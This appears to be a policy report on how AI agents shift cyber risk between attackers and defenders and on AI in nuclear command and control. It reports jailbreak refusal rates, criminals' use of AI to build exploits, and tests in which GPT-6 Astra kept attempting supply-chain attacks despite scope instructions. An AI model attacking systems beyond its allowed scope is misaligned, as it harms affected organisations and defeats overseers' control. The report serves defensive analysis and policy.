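An agent that needs little direction could help a teenager who lacks skill, an intelligence service whose skilled staff are short of time, and a hospital IT department that often lacks both skill and time and must also keep the hospital running. The effect of agents on overall risk depends on which of these shortages they relieve most.

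### Beginners and experts

Who gains more from an agent depends partly on how the gain is measured. Suppose an agent raises a beginner's chance of breaking into a certain kind of network from 1% to 20%, and an expert's from 60% to 90%. The beginner's chance rises twentyfold, but the expert's rises by more percentage points (30 against 19). If a thousand beginners and twenty experts each try once, the beginners' break-ins rise from 10 to 200 and the experts' from 12 to 18. In this invented example, beginners account for nearly all the additional break-ins, although each expert is still far more likely to succeed than each beginner.

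A controlled study can replace the invented numbers with real ones by giving beginners and skilled attackers similar tasks with and without AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a trial that Meta ran in 2024 with 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. They first tried a hacking challenge with the internet but no AI, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

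That trial is weak evidence about today's agents. The volunteers had a chatbot, so they had to carry out its suggestions themselves, and the model was much weaker than current ones. Everyone also did the AI round second, so practice from the first round should have made the AI look more helpful than it was.

A person's own skill limits what they can do with a chatbot's advice, but it may hardly matter when an agent can finish the job alone. One of the OpenAI models that beat Zero Energy did so at a median cost of $168 with no human help, so a beginner with the same access and no safeguards might have done about as well as an expert. Experts keep their advantage where the agent gets stuck, because they can recognise an invented result or judge which lead is worth pursuing. The gap between beginners and experts should therefore shrink on easy targets and could even widen on hard ones.

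Google thinks AI is already helping attackers with modest means get further, according to its September findings, which Townsend (2026) covers in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. "Reach" is a more accurate word here than "skill", because an attacker who can now check a thousand companies for a known weakness, which once took a large staff, may still be unable to hide inside one well-defended ministry for two years. Lesser-resourced attackers also include experts who work alone, and they may gain the most of anyone because agents supply the labour they lack.

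In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) build their case around attackers who want money, have technical skill and are mainly short of labour. Building an attack on a particular program takes about the same work however many people use it, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If agents reduce that work, obscure and badly maintained programs become worth attacking too. Zhuo and colleagues also expect agents to read through stolen files to tailor the extortion to each victim, which used to take too long. They argue that an agent can be a poor hacker and still make money, because the attacker loses so little when an attempt fails. They do not test these claims experimentally.

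Experienced state-backed attackers also gain, because AI saves them hours of work. In May 2026, Google reported that groups linked to China and North Korea had shown particular interest in using AI to find security flaws. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code, and Google thinks the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI.

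Ready-made frameworks help both beginners and skilled attackers. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that criminals and suspected Chinese spies have both tried open-source testing frameworks, and that one group linked to the Chinese state is building its own. A beginner can download a framework but probably can't build a better one. The criminals in Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases got far without that ability, even though they often may not have understood the networks they were in. The public evidence that both groups gain is much stronger than the evidence about which gains more. A reasonable guess is that beginners add more victims than experts do, but less valuable ones.

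### Finding the flaw first

An agent that is good at finding software flaws helps whichever side uses it sooner. If an attacker finds a flaw first, it is a zero-day, but if the software's maker does, it can remove the flaw for everyone who installs the fix.

Defenders start with some advantages, because a program's maker has the source code and can have agents search it for flaws before release. Attackers often have only the finished product. But an attacker may need just one flaw, while the maker has to find nearly all of them.

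Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one. If the maker fixes none, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the maker fixes 90% of them at random, 100 are left, and the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The maker has to fix 99% to bring that down to about 10%.

The calculation assumes that the two sides find different flaws, which is too pessimistic if they use similar models. A software maker who runs the same model before the attacker does, and fixes every flaw it finds, may leave the attacker with very little, even if hundreds of others remain that the model cannot find. In that case, searching before the attacker does matters more than finding every flaw, which is a good argument for giving defenders early access to new models. The argument weakens once an attacker has a better model or a human expert who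 looks in different places.

Google's Chrome browser is an example of how many flaws a software maker can find in its own product. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026), the company fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome released in June 2026, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions. The average rose from about 45 per version to 536. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how its Gemini models automate finding, sorting and fixing flaws.

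Most of those bugs would probably never have led to an attack, and a count of fixes doesn't distinguish trivial bugs from disastrous ones. It also doesn't measure how many flaws remain. If later versions need far fewer fixes, Google is running out of flaws that its agents can find, but if each version needs another 500, attackers still have many to look for.

Chrome is also about the easiest case for a defender. Google owns the code, the AI and the system that delivers updates to people's browsers. A hospital with an old scanner has to wait for the manufacturer to write a fix, then find a time to install it when nobody needs the scanner.

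### The race after a fix comes out

Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it corrects, then target anyone who has not installed it. Such an attack may be easier to build than a zero-day. The exploit_agent system, which Google found on an exposed server, was made to build attacks of this kind.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January to August 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that it attributes the rise in exploitation to attackers' rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to have AI analyse published fixes than search for new flaws.

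Greig describes a case in which defenders found a flaw before attackers did, but some didn't install the fix in time. An agent from the company Hacktron AI, working by itself, found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a security company. Within four days of the public announcement, one group was exploiting the flaw, and by the seventh day five more were too. It is hard to say whether the discovery did more good than harm, because without it the flaw might have stayed unknown for years, or an attacker might have found it and used it against customers who had no fix to install.

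Faster attackers can put an owner in danger even if the owner's habits stay the same. An owner who installs fixes after 20 days is safe from attackers who need 30 days to build a working attack. If those attackers cut that time to four days, the same owner is exposed for 16 days.

Defenders also have more fixes to install. Public disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Greig cites a US government count of more than 67,000 new flaws so far in 2026. Google knew of 141 that attackers had exploited by the end of August, or very roughly one in 500. Nobody can reliably predict which flaws those will be, so IT departments can't keep the work manageable by fixing only those. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they still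 made up only 3% of the total. Markovic adds that defenders now also have to deal with a flood of AI-written attack code that is claimed to work but doesn't.

Francis deSouza, who runs Google's cloud security business, thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects developers to build AI flaw-finding into their work until code is harder to exploit than ever, but calls the transition "a critical window of risk". His forecast seems plausible for new software whose makers can afford the tools, but equipment that no longer gets updates will stay at risk until someone replaces it.

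### What the zero-day counts show

If AI were helping attackers find flaws before defenders do, the number of exploited zero-days should rise. It has risen, but mostly in August 2026, when Google counted 22, according to Markovic. The 2025 average was about eight a month. Woollacott gives an average of 11 a month for January to August 2026, but without August it falls to about nine.

An average of eleven zero-days a month over eight months gives a total of about 88. Excluding August's 22 leaves about 66 for the first seven months, or between nine and ten a month. The table shows this alongside the yearly totals in SecurityWeek's *Google*.

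| Period | Exploited zero-days | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| January to July 2026 | about 66 | about 9.4 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

Until August, attackers were using zero-days only slightly faster than in 2023, when no one yet had a capable hacking agent. If zero-days turned up independently at the earlier rate, a month with 22 or more, like August, would occur about once in 3,000 months. August was less unusual than that estimate implies, because one group may use several zero-days together and one investigation may uncover a batch. One month is too little to establish a trend, but it is a reason to watch the later counts closely.

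Flaws that already had a fix contributed more to the increase than zero-days did. The number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. If the zero-day figures cover the same set of flaws, the number that attackers exploited only after a fix was available rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, which is 60% of the increase. This agrees with Google's explanation.

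None of these counts isolates the effect of AI. They can rise because detection has improved, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its numbers may change as it learns of past incidents. Its count fell by 22 between 2023 and 2024 and rose by 12 the year after, so it varies considerably for reasons other than AI.

Investigators usually can't tell who was responsible for an attack, let alone whether a model helped. SecurityWeek reports that researchers had attributed fewer than half of the 2025 zero-days, most often to spyware companies and China. The growth in high-risk disclosures also has partly ordinary causes, which Google identifies as a wider range of affected software makers and some makers announcing many flaws at once.

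Google calls a flaw a zero-day only if attackers used it before a fix was publicly available. If a maker speeds up and releases the fix one day before the first attack, the count falls by one, though the attack still happens and may hit just as many victims. A flaw that a spyware company uses against one journalist's phone also counts the same as one that criminals use against ten thousand businesses.

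### A zero-day exploit thought to be AI-built

In its May 2026 report, Google did connect AI to one particular zero-day. It believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Google had never before found an attacker with such an exploit for a zero-day. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let intruders skip the second step of a two-step login, but they still needed a valid password.

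Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, because the code contained long teaching-style explanations, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. Google did not think the criminals had used its Gemini model.

Those signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the rest. Google also argues that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, which ordinary scanners tend to miss because nothing crashes, and that language models are comparatively good at noticing such contradictions. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

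Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in how the criminals had set up the exploit probably interfered with its use, so the attack might have failed anyway. In this first known case, the attackers were experienced and AI apparently did the work that few people could do before, but they still made mistakes in the rest. More careful criminals would leave fewer signs of AI in their code, so later cases will be harder to recognise.

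### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Defenders' head start depends largely on who can use the best models, and providers can control that only while they run the models themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, includes two levels of cyber skill, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

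OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High. On August 7 it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two zero-days that nobody had planted. Specialists also watched it find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

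This is strong evidence of skill at finding flaws. Whether it amounts to "many" well-protected critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided that its model had crossed it. A company has some commercial reasons to avoid the label, since it requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to put them in place. But the label can also help a company commercially, because a reputation for power helps sell models.

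### Refusals and restricted access

Jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to give help that its rules forbid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

The share of attackers who succeed could be higher or lower than 8.5%, because that figure depends on which jailbreaks are in OpenAI's set, and real attackers may use better or worse ones. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, and a request that gets past them still has to get past OpenAI's other checks. Refusals help those checks by making accounts that keep sending forbidden requests easier to notice. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk and follows their activity over a longer period.

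A provider could refuse 100% of harmful cyber requests by refusing every question about security, but this would badly hurt defenders. A request to test whether a security flaw is real looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital or a thief. OpenAI therefore considers who the customer is as well as what they request. It planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

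OpenAI admits that the safeguards will at first interfere with more legitimate work than it would like, including defensive work. It doesn't say how often they wrongly stop a defender, so the 91.5% shows only one side of the trade-off. Large software makers and security companies are likely to pass vetting easily, but a small water company may not have anyone to fill in the application. Vetted access could therefore widen the gap between strong and weak defenders, even if it helps defenders overall.

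Attackers do not always respect the restrictions. In May, Google described organised efforts to get large-scale anonymous access to commercial models. A provider can close such accounts only after finding them.

### Six or seven months

Restricted access matters less once open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated that they trail the best models by six to seven months in cyber skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Defenders therefore have roughly that long to use a new level of skill before anyone can download a model that has it. Counting from OpenAI's September rating of GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models would match it in March or April 2027, which fits the NCSC's forecast for that year.

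The date is rough because the gap could shrink or grow, and because a model that matches Astra's test scores might still do worse on a long attack. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, though that would hardly stop an intelligence service or a rich criminal group.

Six months of early access gives a company like Google time to search Chrome for flaws several times. It may be too short to help a factory that updates its equipment once a year. The factory benefits only if the equipment's maker finds the flaw, writes the fix and gets it installed before attackers gain the same access.

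Zhuo and colleagues doubt that restrictions can hold for long, since models can leak and other developers can build their own. They want defenders to train attacking agents inside closed, audited cyber ranges, then pass what those agents learn to agents that can only defend. This would help defenders anticipate attacks. But if restricted models tend to leak, the attacking agents could leak too, and leaking a model trained specifically to attack would be more harmful.

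### Removing attack material from training

Leaving certain material out of a model's training data is a safeguard that remains after someone downloads the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released on October 23, 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber attack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

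The removal took away about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model and doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. If an attack needed ten such tasks in a row with no retries, the chance of finishing would fall from 37% to 12%. Real attacks allow retries, and their steps differ from test questions, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

In February, Zhuo and colleagues had predicted that removing data would have little effect. They argued that hacking skill comes mostly from general reasoning and programming, which no developer wants to remove, and that an agent with tools can look up what it never learned. The 81% result supports their prediction. Still, a measure that doubles the failure rate is worth having when the provider's other safeguards no longer apply. Moonshot's scores don't show how long the reduction would last if someone trained the model further.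 Defenders who use the same model also lose some of this skill.

### Data that would show which side is gaining

A new trial of beginners and experts should use current agents rather than chatbots and run on a closed cyber range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 people with an agent and 93 without among both the beginners and the experts, or about 370 in total. They should also record each time a person stepped in to get the agent back on track, because expertise would show in those interventions.

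The most useful number to know about attackers and defenders is how often they find the same flaws. Software makers could start by comparing two teams of their own. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program, another finds 150, and 100 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 300. Together the teams have found 250, so about 50 remain. If only ten flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 3,000, with 2,660 still to find. This method underestimates the total when both teams find the same easy flaws, but it would still be far more informative than a count of fixes.

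Makers and security companies could also publish four dates for each serious flaw: when the maker learned of it, when the fix came out, when the first known attack happened, and when half of the owners had installed the fix. Defenders are gaining if it becomes more common for half of the owners to have installed the fix before the first known attack. Researchers should report the dates separately for large and small organisations, since an average could improve while small ones fall further behind.

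Restricted releases give some software makers a powerful model months before others, which creates a natural experiment. Researchers could compare attacks on the two groups' products before and after open-weight models catch up, adjusting for AI providers' tendency to choose the most important software makers first. If the early group's products then suffered no fewer successful attacks than expected, the makers may have found too few vulnerabilities, or their customers may have taken too long to install the fixes. Data on when customers installed the fixes would help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

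## Three views on agents in military and nuclear command

Like software makers and hospitals, armed forces have to cope with agents whether or not they use any, but they also have to decide how much of their own command work to hand over to AI. Almost nobody in the public debate wants a machine to decide to launch nuclear weapons. People disagree about using AI for the work around that decision, such as detecting an attack, judging what it means, drawing up options and getting the order to the forces.

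US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces, and many officers want AI to speed up command work while a person still makes the decisions (the faster-command view). Other specialists think AI can shape what leaders believe long before they make a decision, and that keeping a person in charge of the decision therefore doesn't address the main danger (the upstream view). A third group wants states to agree to keep AI out of some functions and to check that their rivals comply (the agreed-limits view).

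All three groups usually talk about "AI", which covers very different software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out that nuclear forces have used automation for decades. Each AI program in today's nuclear command systems does one job, such as identifying a missile launch or predicting when a part will fail. Planners have tended to prefer deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, because they can check its reasoning. An agent is much harder to check, since it may produce a different plan each time. Mishra and Reiner nevertheless expect that in the next few years, teams of agents will be able to generate and compare military options within seconds.

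### The case for faster command

A president would have tens of minutes at best to respond to a nuclear attack, and staff work uses up some of that time. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as saying in November 2024 that he wanted to use AI to bring the president options in "a couple of minutes" rather than "a couple of hours". Suppose a warning leaves 20 minutes for a response, and AI cuts the staff work from ten minutes to two. The president then has 18 minutes to think instead of ten, enough to call an ally or wait for another radar reading.

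Faster planning could also give the president more options. A staff that needs hours to work out a new option can offer only the plans it prepared in advance, which may not suit the crisis. With faster planning, the staff could suggest a limited response, or give a reason to wait, while the president still has time to consider it.

AI can also help people use information that they would otherwise miss. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system at the North American air defence command that combines data from more than 300 sensors. That data used to be held in separate systems, so nobody saw all of it together. Better warning makes a president less likely to mistake a harmless event for an attack, and a real attack less likely to go unnoticed.

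Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to route orders from the president to the forces. In a war, an enemy may have compromised some communication links, and Neuman thinks a human operator could not work out quickly enough which ones were safe. AI routing would help meet the "always" half of the always/never requirement, which is that a valid order must get through. Another officer on the same panel suggested using AI to predict equipment failures and spot cyber threats.

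Supporters also argue that the present system must change. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that its architecture dates from the 1960s and that many of its analogue components are only now being replaced by digital ones. Hays wants the new system to include AI, as long as it makes the system more resilient and leaves people in meaningful control. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

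The officers also recognise the risks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that Cotton called for research into cascading errors, unexpected behaviour and the indirect influence of AI on nuclear decisions. These are the main concerns of the upstream view.

The faster-command view is weakest where it relies on a person to check the AI. Neuman wants a person in the loop because an AI system's output is only as good as its data, which somebody may have corrupted. But he wants AI because people cannot process the data fast enough. A person who sees only the output can't check it without another source of information and time to use it.

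### What leaders believe before they decide

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), published in *Arms Control Today*, makes the fullest case for the upstream view. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that a nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process involving many systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems. Many ordinary intelligence systems, sensors and networks also feed into that process, and nobody has a complete list of them.

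An error in one system can therefore spread to others and may then look like confirmation. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each have a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an attack during a crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong at once is one in a million. Now suppose the same AI model interprets the data from both and has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that makes both report an attack. Each system on its own is almost as reliable as before, but a false double warning is about a hundred times more likely, and the president would mistake it for agreement between two independent sources.

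Shanahan also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially under stress. The bias is harder to resist if leaders don't know that AI was involved. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's conventional forces. If a colleague uses that summary in an assessment of the enemy's nuclear intentions, the president may not know that a model wrote part of it.

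Agents add to these problems because they can act across several systems without anyone approving each step. Shanahan expects armed forces to adopt agents, which he thinks pose "enormous risks" to nuclear operations. He argues that enforcing limits on an agent will be much harder than directing it towards a task. The AI Security Institute's tests partly support his argument, since a sentence about scope greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attempted supply-chain attacks but did not end them.

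Supporters of the upstream view also question whether speed is an advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and leaves time for restraint. Cotton could reply that faster staff work gives the president more of that time. He would be right if the president got the eight minutes saved in the earlier example. But the saving would make the crisis more dangerous if commanders used those minutes to act sooner, or if a rival expected them to and hurried its own response.

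The upstream view is harder to test than the faster-command view. Shanahan accepts that some of AI's effects may differ little from those of older technology, and that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a crisis. He also accepts that AI could improve warning and make weapons safer. AI's effects need to be compared with the mistakes that people and conventional software already make, but nobody has published the figures needed to do this.

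Sources also disagree somewhat about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, which discusses "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Participants in the February meeting assumed that some parts of the system already used AI. Different meanings of "AI" may explain some of the disagreement, but STRATCOM seems to state its intent fairly clearly.

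Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants studies of how AI in neighbouring systems could influence a decision. Neither recommendation depends on settling the matter, and supporters of faster command could accept both because neither would stop them from using AI. A president could not judge from disclosure alone whether the AI was right, but would at least know what to ask about.

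### Closing some functions by agreement

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He wants the main nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He would also require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and have independent auditors check their practices.

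Even enemies have a reason to agree on such limits. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that a state should want its rivals to keep people in charge of their weapons, even if it doesn't trust those people, as long as it thinks a fully automated system would be worse. Each side could then accept a limit on its own forces in exchange for the same limit on the other's.

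Such a promise is of little use if nobody can check it. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, illustrate the difficulty with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can check an AI model in this way. Researchers can partly examine a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet show that it will not recommend a catastrophic escalation in a future crisis.

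Fujimoto and Benz therefore propose research into verification rather than a finished treaty. States could agree to open parts of a military AI system to inspectors, such as its code, training data or activity logs, while keeping the rest secret. They could also monitor how much computing power goes into military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in general ones, but say this needs testing.

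In a paper for the February meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that no particular amount of computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because its data, design and training methods also matter. Inspectors have no equivalent of the rough figure they can give for how much plutonium a bomb needs. A limit on computing power would also miss a modest model that gives bad advice to a general.

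Some critics of arms control argue that inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, or that agreements do nothing about the conflicts that cause wars. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge both criticisms and add that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research can serve medicine or warfare. They expect verification to be even harder for AI.

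How hard an agreement would be to verify depends on what it forbids. If two states agreed that a person must physically act before a weapon can launch, inspectors might be able to check the equipment without understanding any AI model. An officer could break a ban on AI advice to commanders by using a separate computer, leaving inspectors nothing to find. The easiest limit to check is therefore the one on launch, which states are least tempted to automate and which, on the upstream view, is the smaller part of the danger.

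Participants in the February meeting doubted that states could copy the nuclear non-proliferation system for AI, and preferred to start with smaller agreements. After the discussion, the Federation of American Scientists drew up its own policy options, one of which would require new tests and authorisation before anyone moves an AI tool from a supporting role, such as maintenance, to a more sensitive one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even if AI models change every few months.

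The politics are discouraging, though. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that spring's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document. There has been more progress on dialogue between governments. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification. Lonergan compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which aimed to prevent misunderstandings without limiting anyone's weapons.

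A state can also make a nuclear accident less likely by strengthening its own safeguards, whether or not its rivals do the same. In February, five security organisations from several regions endorsed nuclear "fail-safe" measures in a joint statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), citing AI in warning and threat assessment as one reason.

### What governments have promised

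No nuclear-armed state has accepted a binding international limit on AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements in favour of human control by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Some of the statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the work that informs it.

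In the best-known commitment, made on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two governments had said so together. The commitment is narrow and would allow an agent to write every option the president sees. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes it as "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to give up that decision.

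In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise, in a joint paper for an NPT conference, to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI, but "informing" could cover an agent that prepares a threat assessment or a list of options. Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI used similar wording, but the published version left out nuclear weapons.

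In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon restated the narrower position. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior defence official as saying that a human would stay in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". In May, the Trump administration's report to the NPT conference returned to the broader wording, which covers informing and executing the president's decisions.

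| Commitment | Legal force | Does it cover agents that plan or advise? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Not binding | Yes, if their work is critical to informing a decision |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not binding | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | US law, but only a statement of policy | Not explicitly; it covers safeguards, checking orders and carrying them out |
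| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not binding | Yes, inside nuclear command systems |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | Not binding | No, only decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Not binding | Yes, if their work informs the president's decision |

Section 1638 is the only entry in the table that is part of a national law. Hays explains that Congress declared that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the need for human action to carry it out. The word "should" makes this a statement of policy rather than a ban. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further and prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that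 negotiators had agreed with the House on December 8. A ban on AI launch decisions would bind the Pentagon if it became law, but it would not stop planners from using agents.

In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. That covers much more than launch, but it would not clearly cover the neighbouring intelligence systems that worry Shanahan. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

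The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, which puts China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans involved in informing nuclear decisions, so they may object less to the principle than to letting other states define it.

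The other national statements leave a lot open:

- Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. It opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.
- China's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take ultimate responsibility and for weapons systems to stay under human control.
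- Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems.
- India promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.
- Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

Even the broader promises do not specify how closely a person must check an agent's work. A government could claim that a human was involved in informing a decision whether an officer had examined every source or spent thirty seconds on a summary. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions and are not actively discussing how to apply the principle.

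Conventional weapons may get common rules first. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether attackers who use agents could affect nuclear command systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists warned of an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. The victim might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. Supporters of faster command hope that AI will detect such an intrusion and route messages around it. But Hays points out that replacing analogue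 equipment with digital also creates new weaknesses. If an intruder could alter a warning system's data, faster processing would deliver the false warning sooner. An agreement between governments would not stop a criminal or a rogue agent, though a working incident channel could help a government show that it had not ordered the attack.

The views also disagree about whether humans keep real control when agents prepare the decision. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system would leave room for that kind of disobedience. An agent might have helped Petrov by noticing the angle of the sun, or it might have given him a confident summary that made the alarm harder to doubt. The faster-command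 view has strong support if officers with an agent's advice reject false alarms at least as often as officers without it. If they don't, a promise that a person will make the final decision offers much less protection than it appears to.

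## How exposed nuclear command is to attackers who use agents

Nobody outside government can measure how well a nuclear command system would withstand attackers with AI agents, because states classify the designs, the defences and most of what they know about attempted intrusions. The AI Security Institute has tested agents on simulated company networks, but success there, even on a hardened network, is no evidence that an agent could get into a nuclear command system.

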